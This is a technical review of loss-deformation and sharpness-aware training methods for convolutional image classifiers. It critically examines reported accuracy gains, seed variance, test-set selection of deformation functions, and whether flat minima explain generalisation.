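Two methods need only one gradient per step. MSAM takes its perturbation from the momentum that the optimiser already stores. *EMASAM* (Ratchatorn and Tanaka, 2026) keeps a running average of the weights. Starting from that average, it moves a fixed distance in the direction of the current weights, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the current weights. The averaged weights make the final predictions. The table gives the test accuracies that *EMASAM* reports for a batch size of 32 on CIFAR-100 and 1,024 on ImageNet, with the same number of epochs for every method.

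| Method | Gradients per step | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 77.21% | 81.50% | 76.45% |
| Weight averaging alone | 1 | 81.50% | 81.96% | 76.51% |
| MSAM | 1 | 78.16% | 82.27% | 75.83% |
| EMASAM | 1 | 82.34% | 82.96% | 76.87% |
| SS-SAM | 1.5 | 79.91% | 83.03% | 76.64% |
| SAM | 2 | 79.41% | 84.05% | 76.71% |

SAM had the best result on WRN-28-10, but on ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100 plain weight averaging beat it by two points with half the computation. On ImageNet, SAM's lead over SGD was only 0.26 points. Ratchatorn and Tanaka tuned EMASAM's radius on that network and dataset, and its 82.34% is the best result from nine values. SAM and MSAM used radii from earlier papers. The other two columns are fairer to the competing methods because EMASAM's radius was already fixed.

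Ratchatorn and Tanaka also tried random directions at EMASAM's radius of 2, which reduced ImageNet accuracy to 60.58%. This isn't evidence against LPF-SGD, because its noise scales with each filter's weights.

### Comparison with vertical deformation

| Method | Gradients per step | Main settings | Effect on the minima of L | Information used besides the loss value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical deformation | 1 | The function and its coefficients (two for LE, four for AP) | None, if g is strictly increasing and batches are full | None |
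| LPF-SGD | 1, on smaller batches | Noise scale, its growth, M | Raises those with a large trace and can move them | Gradients at random nearby weights |
| Entropy-SGD | 5 to 20 | γ and its growth, k, inner learning rate, inner noise | Raises sharp ones and can merge neighbours | Gradients along a short noisy path |
| SAM | 2 | ρ | Raises sharp ones and can move them | Gradient at one uphill point |
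| Gradient-norm penalty | 2 | λ, r | Keeps them but can add false ones | Change in the gradient over a short distance |
| Largest-eigenvalue penalty | About k + 3 | μ, K, accuracy of the power iteration | Raises those sharper than K and can move them | Largest eigenvalue |

A vertical deformation adds only one multiplication to an ordinary step, so its run time should be almost the same as that of SGD. Searching for a suitable function can cancel this advantage. Foret and colleagues found that ρ = 0.05 was a good default across their experiments, so a new network may need only one SAM run, which takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs. Trying three deformation functions on that network takes more, and Chen and colleagues found none that worked well everywhere.

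A deformation g can be combined with SAM, but it changes only the steps, not which minimum has the lowest worst-case loss. If g is strictly increasing, the highest value of g(L) within the radius is g applied to the highest value of L, so the minima of SAM's objective stay in the same order. SAM uses only the direction of the first gradient, which g leaves unchanged, but the second gradient is multiplied by the slope factor at the uphill point. The loss there is higher if the surface is sharper, so the slope factor depends on sharpness. With LE(1, 0.9) and ρ = 0.05, it is 9.9 at a zero-loss minimum of curvature 1 and 8.6 at one of curvature 15. The deformation therefore scales up the steps slightly more at the flat minimum, although longer steps are supposed to drive the weights out of the sharp one.

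## Accuracy and cost in convolutional image classifiers

Deforming the loss adds almost no computation to a training step, so even a small gain in accuracy would be worthwhile. Nearly all the published figures on these gains come from the two 2020 preprints by Chen, Jin and colleagues, mostly from the second, *Deforming the Loss Surface to Affect the Behaviour of the Optimizer*.

### How the group trained its networks

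The group trained every network from scratch, once on the cross-entropy loss and once on a deformed version of it, with the same settings for both. They used SGD with Nesterov momentum of 0.9 and no dropout, and augmented the data only with random cropping and horizontal flipping. The learning rate fell tenfold at set epochs.

| Networks | Epochs | Batch size | Starting learning rate | Epochs of the cuts | Weight decay |
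|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-20 and -110, CIFAR | 250 | 128 | 0.1 | 100, 150, 200 | 0.0001 |
| ResNet-20 and -110, CIFAR | 250 | 128 | 0.1 | 150, 225 | 0.0005 |
| EfficientNet-B0 and -B1, CIFAR | 250 | 128 | 0.1 | 150, 225 | 0.0001 |
| SE-ResNeXt-29, CIFAR | 300 | 128 | 0.1 | 150, 225 | 0.0005 |
| ResNet-18, PreResNet-18, ResNet-34, ImageNet | 120 | 256 | 0.2 | 30, 60, 90 | 0.0001 |

PreResNet is a ResNet that applies normalisation and ReLU before each convolution instead of after it. SE-ResNeXt splits its layers into parallel branches and learns how much weight to give each channel.

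For CIFAR, each figure is the median test accuracy of five runs. The group gives no number of runs for ImageNet.

### The main results

| Network and data | Original loss | Deformed loss | Gain (points) | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.08% | 92.64% | 0.56 | LE(1, 0.99) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.04% | 92.29% | 0.25 | LE(1, 0.9) |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.24% | 94.43% | 0.19 | LE(1, 0.9) |
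| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 93.73% | 94.19% | 0.46 | LE(1, 0.8) |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 94.89% | 94.91% | 0.02 | AP(10, 1, 1, 1) |
| EfficientNet-B1, CIFAR-10 | 94.49% | 94.87% | 0.38 | AP(1.5, 0.7, 1, 0) |
| SE-ResNeXt-29, CIFAR-10 | 96.15% | 96.39% | 0.24 | AP(10, 1, 1, 1) |
| PreResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 67.03% | 68.49% | 1.46 | AP(2, 1, 2, 1) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 69.76% | 70.67% | 0.91 | AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1) |
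| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 72.96% | 73.63% | 0.67 | AP(2, 1, 2, 1) |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 73.93% | 74.14% | 0.21 | AP(2, 1, 2, 1) |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 77.34% | 78.53% | 1.19 | AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1) |
| EfficientNet-B1, CIFAR-100 | 78.33% | 79.36% | 1.03 | AP(1.5, 0.7, 1, 0) |
| SE-ResNeXt-29, CIFAR-100 | 83.65% | 83.83% | 0.18 | LE(1, 0.3) |
| PreResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.03% | 70.46% | 0.43 | LE(1, 1.9) |
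| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.19% | 70.43% | 0.24 | LE(1, 0.5) |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.51% | 73.61% | 0.10 | LE(1, 0.6) |

All 17 gains are positive. They average 0.30 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 0.26 on ImageNet, and 11 of them are below half a point. The smallest, for EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10, amounts to two test images out of 10,000.

The largest gain, 1.46 points, came from PreResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, one of the weakest baselines. The plain PreResNet-20 scored 2.73 points lower there than the plain ResNet-20, which has the same depth and almost the same number of weights, so the gain still left it 1.27 points behind. The two networks had different weight decay and learning-rate cuts, so PreResNet-20's settings may have been worse for this dataset. On CIFAR-100, the four networks with a weight decay of 0.0001 gained 1.09 points on average, and the three with 0.0005 gained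 0.43. The networks also differ in design, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Slips and changes between the two preprints

In the abstract of the September preprint, the group attributes the 1.46-point gain to ResNet-20. In the results table, that gain is for PreResNet-20, and ResNet-20 gains 0.91 points. The group also claims gains of up to 0.76 points on CIFAR-10, but the largest in the table is 0.56.

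The July preprint explains the second discrepancy. In it, Chen and colleagues reported 91.88% accuracy for the plain PreResNet-20, and 92.64 minus 91.88 is 0.76. By September the baseline had risen to 92.08%, but the group had apparently not updated the text. (The July text gives a third figure, 0.50, for the same comparison.) The change in the baseline matters more than these errors, because it moved by 0.20 points with the same listed settings, and five of the 17 gains are no larger than 0.21.

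The September tables also omit July's results for DenseNets, which connect each layer to all the later ones in its block. Those networks had gained 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and 0.02 on ImageNet. PreResNet-18 on ImageNet gained only 0.03 points in July, after 90 epochs with LE(1, 0.5), but 0.43 in September, after 120 epochs with LE(1, 1.9). The plain network also improved by 0.42 points between July and September, so the longer training raised accuracy about as much as the new deformation did.

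With the July rows, the average gain on ImageNet is 0.10 points instead of 0.26.

### The learning-rate control

A deformation rescales each step, so it may merely correct a badly chosen learning rate. To check this, the group trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 with the original loss, multiplying the whole learning-rate schedule by a constant. The last two columns come from the July preprint.

| Multiple of the learning rate | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
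|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (%) | 69.31 | 69.76 | 69.61 | 69.10 | 67.67 | 66.65 | 63.97 | 62.95 | 53.08 |

No other rate did better than the base rate. The results below are for the deformed losses, all at the base rate. The AP functions have the form AP(a₁, 1, 2, 1), and the result for a₁ = 2 appears only in the July preprint.

| Function | LE(1, 0.60) | LE(1, 0.70) | LE(1, 0.90) | LE(1, 0.99) | AP, a₁ = 2 | AP, a₁ = 5 | AP, a₁ = 18/π | AP, a₁ = 6 | AP, a₁ = 10 |
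|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (%) | 70.22 | 69.80 | 69.92 | 70.03 | 69.53 | 69.60 | 70.67 | 69.82 | 69.19 |

Six of the nine beat the plain network, so no single constant multiplier on the learning rate that the group tried can explain the best results for this network.

The control does not account for weight decay, which is a bigger gap than it looks. If the slope factor were a constant 5, training on the original loss with a learning rate of 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.0001 would produce exactly the same weights at every step, with or without momentum. The group's run at five times the learning rate kept weight decay at 0.0005, five times the value needed for a match.

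In layers with batch normalisation, each step turns the weights by an angle of about √(2ηλ), which the mismatch changes. The angle is 0.010 radians at the group's normal settings and in the matched run, but 0.022 radians in the run the group actually did. This larger angle may be why accuracy fell to 63.97% at five times the learning rate, while AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1), whose slope factor is above 5 for losses between about 0.45 and 1.25, reached 70.67%. A fair control would vary the learning rate and weight decay together.

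The experiments also lack a control that reproduces the deformation's effect with a schedule that doesn't depend on the current loss. With LE(1, 0.99), the slope factor is 1.1 at a loss of 2.30, 2.5 at 0.5 and 9.6 at 0.1. If the training loss is near 0.1 when the schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold, the deformation almost cancels the cut. One could average the slope factor over each epoch of a deformed run, then train on the original loss with the learning rate multiplied, and the weight decay divided, by those averages. If that run did equally well, the benefit would come from a better schedule rather than from the dependence on the loss.

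The July preprint reports a partial version of this test, comparing three LE functions with other learning-rate schedules for PreResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Those schedules included cosine decay and hyperbolic-tangent decay (HTD), which keeps the rate high for longer before lowering it smoothly.

| Training rule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original schedule | 91.88% |
| Three times the learning rate | 92.35% |
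| Ten times the learning rate | 91.52% |
| Cosine schedule | 92.13% |
| HTD schedule | 92.44% |
| LE(1, 0.95) | 92.09% |
| LE(1, 0.99) | 92.64% |
| LE(1, 1) | 92.40% |

The three LE functions average 92.38%, about the same as tripling the learning rate and slightly worse than HTD. Only the best of the three beats HTD, by 0.20 points. The original schedule was clearly not the best available for this network. The same network has the headline gain on CIFAR-100, where neither preprint includes a learning-rate control for it.

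### Choosing the function after seeing the test results

The 17 comparisons use 11 different functions. An unbiased way to choose among them would be to hold back part of the training set, pick the function that performs best on that part, and use the test images once at the end. The group describes no validation split, only the usual training and test sets, and does not state whether a run's accuracy comes from its last epoch or its best one.

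If the group chose each function by its test accuracy, the reported gains mix the effect of the deformation with the effect of picking the highest score. The ResNet-20 results on CIFAR-100 show how large the second effect could be. The nine functions average 69.86%, only 0.10 points above the plain network. The best function, AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1), scored 0.81 points above that average, so most of its 0.91-point gain over the plain network depends on it being truly better than the other eight. The nearly identical functions with a₁ = 5 and a₁ = 6 scored 1.07 and 0.85 points lower than it did.

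Taking a function that did well on one network and testing it on another avoids part of this problem. AP(2, 1, 2, 1), which produced the 1.46-point gain for PreResNet-20, scored 0.23 points below the original loss on ResNet-20.

### How much chance alone could produce

A network's accuracy varies between training runs because the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the images. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured this variation on CIFAR-10 with up to 10,000 seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found an average accuracy of 94.42% on the same dataset, but some seeds gave more than 95%, and some pairs of runs differed by more than a point. Going from 94.42% to 95% removes about a tenth of the errors, so changing only the seed can produce a gain of that size.

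According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), Jordan found in 2023 that seeds that did better on one set of test images did no better on average on a second set.

Chen and colleagues give no spread for their five runs, so it must be estimated from other papers. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained a ResNet-18 fifty times on each CIFAR dataset. The widths of the confidence intervals imply a standard deviation between runs of about 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites Picard's results for ResNet-50 across 50 seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a gap of 0.5 points between the best and the worst. Picard used pretrained networks, so the spread for networks trained from scratch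 is probably larger.

Suppose that deformation has no effect and that the group tried nine functions on each network, as it did for ResNet-20. If accuracies are normally distributed, the median of five runs has a standard deviation 0.54 times that of a single run. The best of nine such medians is on average 1.49 of the median's standard deviations above the true value, and in one case in 20 it exceeds the baseline's median by more than 3.4 of them. For ImageNet, the table is based on the assumption of one run per figure.

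| Data | Spread of one run | Spread of the reported figure | Average gain by chance | Gain that chance exceeds one time in 20 | Reported gains above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 3 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 5 of 7 |
| ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 1 of 3 |

By this estimate, chance could explain about half the gains, but not those near or above one point on CIFAR-100. If the spread were twice as large, five of the 17 gains would still be too large for chance to explain, four of them on CIFAR-100.

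The spread may well be larger than Huang reports. The AP functions with a₁ at 5, 18/π and 6 are nearly identical, yet their scores have a standard deviation of 0.57 points, over four times the 0.13 in the table. If noise of that size were typical, picking the best of nine functions would gain 0.84 points on average, almost all of ResNet-20's 0.91-point gain. Three scores give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, though, and one of them is the highest of all nine, which inflates it. The scores of all nine functions have a standard deviation of 0.43, some of which must come from real differences between the functions.

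The run of 17 gains is less impressive than it seems. If the group had fixed one function in advance and it had no effect, the chance of 17 gains in a row would be 1 in 131,072. But if the group tried nine functions with no effect on each network and kept the best, that one would beat the baseline nine times out of ten, because the baseline has only a one-in-ten chance of being the highest of ten equal candidates. The chance of 17 gains in a row would then be about one in six, or one in 44 with four functions per network. The group does not report in its preprints how many functions it tried on the other networks, and the estimate depends on this number more than on anything else.

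### Why five runs are too few for small gains

Reporting the median of five runs is better practice than reporting a single run, which can be misleading. In Du's *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gained 2.29 points from label smoothing in a single run, but 1.82 on average over three seeds. Label smoothing with stronger augmentation gained 0.32 points in a single run and 0.93 on average.

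Du proposes a stricter test, in which the researcher trains models with the old and new methods using the same seeds and records the difference for each seed. A permutation test then randomly flips the signs of these differences to see how often chance produces an average as large as the one observed. Du allows a claim of improvement only if this happens less than 5% of the time and a bootstrap confidence interval for the average lies entirely above zero.

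None of Du's comparisons passed the significance test, not even one on text data where all three seeds agreed closely. No comparison with three seeds could have passed, because two of the eight ways to assign the signs (all positive and all negative) give the largest absolute average, so the p-value cannot fall below 25%. Du expects the test to become useful from five seeds, but the minimum is then 2 in 32, or 6.25%, which is still too high. At least six seeds are needed. The CIFAR experiments used five runs per method, so they could not have passed this test even if the deformed network had won every time. This is partly a limitation of the test, whose lowest possible p-value depends only on the number of seeds, but a less strict test on five runs would still have trouble detecting gains of 0.2 points.

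### Run time and the cost of tuning

In the group's ResNet-34 runs on ImageNet, a training epoch took 1,202.71 seconds with the original loss and 1,192.77 seconds with LE(1, 0.6). Validation took 36.22 and 36.29 seconds, respectively.

The deformed version was 0.8% faster, which must be a timing fluctuation, since one extra logarithm and exponential per batch cannot save time. The time a deformation adds is therefore too small to show up in this measurement, which is the best-supported claim in either preprint.

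The figure does not include the search for a function. At about 1,240 seconds per epoch with validation, one run of 120 epochs takes 41 hours on the group's two GPUs. Trying all 11 functions from the results table once each would take 19 days. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, testing nine functions five times each takes 45 runs, compared with five for the plain network.

A default function that worked everywhere would avoid most of this computation. LE(1, 0.60) is perhaps the best candidate, because it is among the mildest of the functions and gained 0.46 points on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-100. All four LE functions beat the baseline there, by 0.23 points on average. But even if LE had no effect, the baseline would come last of the five about one time in five, and ResNet-20 is the only network for which the September preprint reports more than one LE function.

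### Later papers and replications

The 2024 paper by Chen, Jin and Shang extended the tests to language tasks and to adversarial robustness, meaning accuracy on images altered to fool the network. In 2026 Chen and colleagues reported consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with negligible extra computation. Their headline figure of 1.46 points on CIFAR-100 is the same as in July 2020, so it adds no new evidence for that gain. They now correctly credit it to PreResNet-20.

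A public link to the code makes the results easier to check, but no independent group seems to have published a replication in the six years since the first preprint.

Checking the largest claimed gain, 1.46 points, would take little compute. By the usual rule for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, each method needs about 16σ²/δ² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gain. Two or three runs of PreResNet-20 per method would be enough to detect the 1.46-point gain, even if σ were twice Huang's figure, and a few more would allow a search over the baseline's learning rate and weight decay. A gain of 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 needs about ten runs per method. The 0.10-point gain for ResNet-34 on ImageNet needs 16 per method, which would take 55 days on two GPUs for both methods together.

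## Whether flatness explains better test accuracy

Even if the larger gains on CIFAR-100 are real, Chen and colleagues' explanation needs separate evidence that a deformed loss leads the optimiser to a flatter minimum and that networks at flatter minima do better on new images. A deformation could flatten the minimum without improving accuracy, or improve accuracy for some other reason.

### Comparing flatness fairly

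A deformation g rescales the curvature at every minimum, so flatness on the deformed surface depends on g as well as on the network. Multiplying the loss by 0.1 makes every minimum look ten times flatter without changing any predictions. With g(L) = ½L², every minimum with zero loss has zero curvature on the deformed surface, however sharp it is on the original surface. A fair comparison of flatness therefore uses the original loss and the same images for every network.

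Even then, the length of the weights can distort the result. In a layer with batch normalisation, where only the direction of the weights matters, multiplying a filter's weights by c divides the curvature along those weights by c². By the earlier calculation, a constant slope factor of 10 makes the squared length of the weights settle at ten times its usual value. The curvature then drops to a tenth, even if the network computes the same function. A deformation could therefore meet its lower stability threshold just by making the weights longer.

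Li and colleagues showed that the apparent width of a minimum can be a misleading guide to test accuracy. They trained a nine-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192, and plotted the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. Without weight decay, the small-batch minimum looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the small-batch minimum looked sharp and the large-batch one wide. The small-batch network had the lower test error both times (7.37% against 11.07% without weight decay, and 6.00% against 10.19% with it). The widths reversed because small batches mean more updates per epoch, so weight decay shrinks the weights more often, and a fixed displacement disturbs small weights more than large ones.

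Their remedy, filter normalisation, works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction d, with one Gaussian random number for each weight.
2. Rescale the part of d that belongs to each filter until it is as long as the filter itself.
3. Plot L(w* + αd) for values of α around zero.

At α = 0.1, every filter moves by a tenth of its length. In plots of this kind, the large-batch minima were sharper than the small-batch ones with and without weight decay, which agrees with the test errors, but the differences were much smaller than in the first plots. Li and colleagues also found flatter surfaces around wider networks. Making a 56-layer ResNet eight times as wide cut its test error from 5.89% to 3.93%, but this is weak evidence that flatness was the cause, since a wider network also has more capacity.

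### What a random direction can miss

Li and colleagues point out that the curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of all the curvatures of the loss surface. Two ResNet-20 networks, each with about 270,000 weights and a Hessian trace of 1,000, could have largest eigenvalues of 20 and 100. Along a random direction of length 1, the curvature would average 1,000/270,000, or 0.0037, in both. Filter normalisation changes how much each filter counts, but the result is still an average, so the two curves could look alike although one minimum is five times as sharp.

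The stability argument for deformation concerns the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but a flatter loss curve mostly reflects a smaller trace, which is a different prediction.

Measuring the eigenvalue directly would not take much compute. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) is open-source software that finds the largest eigenvalues, the trace and the distribution of all the eigenvalues without storing the Hessian. Each step of the eigenvalue search takes about as much compute as computing one gradient on the same images, so 20 steps on 5,000 training images would use about as much as two epochs of CIFAR training.

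### The curves for ResNet-20

The September preprint of 2020 shows filter-normalised loss curves for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. The more a function steepened low losses, the flatter the curve around the final weights:

| Loss used in training | Curve around the final weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AP(10, 1, 2, 1) | Flattest | 69.19% |
| AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1) | Flatter than with the original loss | 70.67% |
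| Original loss | Reference | 69.76% |
| ½L² | Sharper than with the original loss | 69.60% |

The curves fall in the order the group's design rule predicts, which is some evidence that deformation leads to flatter minima in this one network. The accuracies do not follow that order. The flattest network was the least accurate of the four, 0.57 points below the untouched baseline.

The preprint's explanation, a higher training loss, is reasonable, but it means that flatness alone is not enough for good accuracy. In the full-batch experiments of Cohen and colleagues, sharpness also tended to rise during training, so a network that has fitted its images less well may be flat partly because its training has not progressed as far.

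Four accuracies are weak evidence, particularly when nearly identical functions gave scores about a point apart. The 2026 paper claims that deformation finds "significantly flatter minima", and its abstract again bases this on visualisations of the loss surface.

### One function, many sharpness values

The best-known objection to flatness as an explanation comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) and uses a property of ReLU. Multiplying a unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one can multiply one layer's weights by a positive α and divide the next layer's by α without changing the function the network computes.

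The smallest example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output:

f(x) = θ₂ max(0, θ₁x)

With positive weights and a single training example, x = 1 with target 1, the squared-error loss is L = ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)². Every pair with θ₁θ₂ = 1 is a minimum with zero loss and computes the same function, max(0, x). The Hessian at each of these minima has eigenvalues 0 and θ₁² + θ₂².

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Sharpness | Highest loss within a distance of 0.05 |
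|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.0026 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 12.5 |

All three networks give the same output for every possible input, so they have the same accuracy on any test set. But at a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first minimum but not at the other two.

Dinh and colleagues prove the general version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima of arbitrarily high sharpness. In deeper networks, the rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so counting sharp directions does not avoid the problem. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition fails in the opposite way, because the connected region of nearly constant loss around any minimum has infinite volume, which makes all minima equally flat.

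The argument has limits. In the example, rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit but cannot lower it below 2, so every flat minimum has sharp equivalents, but a sharp minimum need not have a flat one. (Layers with normalisation have no such lower limit, because lengthening their weights keeps reducing the sharpness.) The proof also covers only which minima exist, not which ones training reaches.

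Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, tested what happens when training continues from a rescaled network. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 500 MNIST images and rescaled its weights with α = 5.9 at epoch 639. The sharpness jumped, then fell quickly as training continued, and the network returned to almost the same function as before. Ordinary training therefore seems to avoid the sharp equivalents that rescaling creates, which makes the objection less damaging in practice. But sharpness also changed a great deal in this experiment while the function hardly changed.

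### Measures that allow for rescaling

Researchers have answered Dinh and colleagues by changing how they measure flatness. Relative flatness multiplies the curvature of each layer by the squared length of that layer's weights. In the example above, the first layer's curvature is θ₂² and its squared weight is θ₁², so the product is 1 in every row of the table.

Adaptive sharpness is also a worst-case measure, but it expresses the change in each weight as a fraction of that weight. When the vector of these fractions has length at most 0.05, the highest loss is 0.0026 for all three networks. ASAM, a variant of SAM, uses this measure in training.

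Zhang and colleagues warn that flatness measures that correct for rescaling layer by layer still fail when single units are rescaled. If a layer has two hidden units and all the weights are 1, the squared length of the layer's weights is 2 and the trace of its curvature is 2, so the measure, which is their product, is 4. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 0.1 and its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the measure to 1.01 × 101, or about 102.

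A newer measure applies relative flatness to convolutional networks. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, consider networks whose last convolutional layer feeds an average over all image positions and then a softmax. For one image, the trace of the Hessian with respect to that layer's weights has an exact formula:

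tr H = ‖φ‖² × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Here φ is the average patch that enters the layer, and pⱼ is the network's predicted probability for class j. The program needs no random sampling or second derivatives. Taleghani and colleagues then correct for the length of the weights and report a strong positive correlation between the resulting measure and the generalisation gap across families of convolutional networks.

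The formula also ties flatness closely to confidence. With two classes and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.18. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.02. If φ stays the same, the more confident network looks nine times flatter, although both choose the same class. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in an MNIST network that reached zero training errors at epoch 140. For 1,000 further epochs, its loss and sharpness kept falling while its classifications stayed the same. A difference in flatness is therefore hard to interpret unless the two networks have similar training losses, and deformation changes the training loss.

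### Does flatness track test accuracy?

Several large comparisons favour some version of the hypothesis. *Do Sharpness-Based Optimizers Improve Generalization in Medical Image Analysis?* (Hassan, Vakanski and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Jiang and colleagues ranked 40 measures by how well they predicted generalisation on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and Dziugaite and colleagues examined 24 with tests designed to detect causal relations. In both studies, many measures based on the size of the network or its weights did poorly, while measures derived from PAC-Bayes theory, which are based on how much noise in the weights a network can tolerate, were among the promising ones. A third comparison, of 25 measures on medical images, ranked the PAC-Bayes measures first.

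*Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) instead trains networks on one dataset and tests them on another. Its criteria, which are based on the spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues, changed along with accuracy when the dataset changed. This makes them useful for predicting accuracy, but it does not show that lowering them would raise accuracy.

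Zhang and colleagues obtained less favourable results. To get networks that all fitted the same training images but differed widely in test accuracy, they added mislabelled images to the training set, from none up to as many as there were correct ones. One task was to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 500 training images, and the other was to separate cars from cats in CIFAR-10, with 5,000. They used a small fully connected network and a ResNet-50, and measured sharpness using Keskar's method at the epoch when the training error first reached zero.

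With plain SGD, flatter networks tended to have higher test accuracy, though with a lot of scatter. The correlation broke down when the small network was trained with Adam or with Entropy-SGD, which is designed to seek flat regions. These optimisers changed the flatness but left test accuracy about the same as with SGD. The same breakdown appeared with flatness measures based on Hessian eigenvalues and after longer training. For ResNet-50, switching from SGD to Adam weakened the correlation less.

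A different quantity held up with every optimiser. P(f) is the probability that a network with random initial weights happens to compute the function f. For a function with no training errors on m images, a known bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

With m = 500 and δ = 0.05, a function with P = 10⁻²⁰ is guaranteed an error of at most 9.8%, and one with P = 10⁻⁶⁰ at most 28.2%. P(f) measures the total volume of weights that give the function, and Zhang and colleagues regard flatness as an imperfect local indicator of that volume. On this view, functions with a large volume are easier to find and are usually flatter and more accurate on new images, but a method that only finds a flatter spot within the same function's volume does not improve accuracy.

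I would be too quick to carry this straight over to loss deformation, though.

The mislabelled images change test accuracy far more than any deformation does, and a measure that ranks such different networks may not detect a one-point gain. Zhang and colleagues note that the choice of optimiser usually matters little on that scale.

Taleghani and colleagues also mention experiments in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue was sometimes negatively correlated with the generalisation gap, meaning that sharper networks tended to generalise better.

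### Changing flatness on purpose

Correlations cannot show what would happen if one made a network flatter, so experiments that change flatness directly are more useful. Han, Adilova and colleagues ran such experiments in 2025 on grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. According to a summary by Taleghani and colleagues, relative flatness consistently predicted when generalisation would begin, and a penalty that pushed networks away from flat solutions delayed it considerably. Interfering with neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations tend to cluster by class, had no such effect. The delay suggests that flatness helps a network to generalise sooner. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that flatness is "necessary", because it does not show that a network without flatness would never generalise.

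Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Optimum Shifting*, move a network's weights from a sharp minimum to a flatter one while keeping the training loss the same, and report better generalisation. This removes the difference in training loss, which was the main complication in the ResNet-20 curves. But the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues can also flatten a minimum without changing the training loss, and it cannot change the accuracy. Any gain from shifting must therefore come from a change in the network's outputs on images outside the training set, and flatness can help only if moving towards it tends to improve those outputs.

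Hassan and colleagues compared optimisers that seek flatness in different ways, with Adam as the baseline. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The main dataset had 2,405 breast ultrasound images, 886 of benign and 1,519 of malignant tumours. They also used chest X-rays and images of colon tissue.

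SAM improved all four networks consistently, and the Hessian measures showed flatter surfaces with SAM than with Adam in every case. The variants did worse:

| Optimiser | What it adds to SAM | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASAM | Measures distance relative to the weights | Better for convolutional networks, not for transformers |
| GSAM | Also reduces the gap between the worst-case and the ordinary loss | Inconsistent |
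| WSAM | Adjustable weight on sharpness | Inconsistent |
| CR-SAM | Penalty on the Hessian trace and gradient length | Inconsistent |

GSAM and CR-SAM target curvature more directly than SAM, so they should have done at least as well if flatness were all that mattered. Tuning could explain part of the difference, because the variants have more settings, or wider ranges of them, to search. Chen and colleagues (2026) cite another reason for doubt, a 2023 study by Wen, Li and Ma. According to its title, sharpness-minimisation algorithms "do not only minimize sharpness" to generalise better.

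### Other explanations for a gain from deformation

The group's July tests on PreResNet-20 suggested that a deformation may work mainly as a better learning-rate schedule. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes related optimisers that use the geometry of a surface built from the square root or the logarithm of the loss. The logarithmic version also makes the learning rate fall as training proceeds, without anyone having to set a schedule.

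A learning-rate schedule can also affect test accuracy through flatness. Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, argue that when the learning rate exceeds the stability threshold, the sharpest directions of the Hessian rotate, and this drives the weights towards flatter regions. The rotation grows with the learning rate. If they are right, raising the learning rate at the right time would also lead to a flatter minimum, and the dependence on the loss would add nothing.

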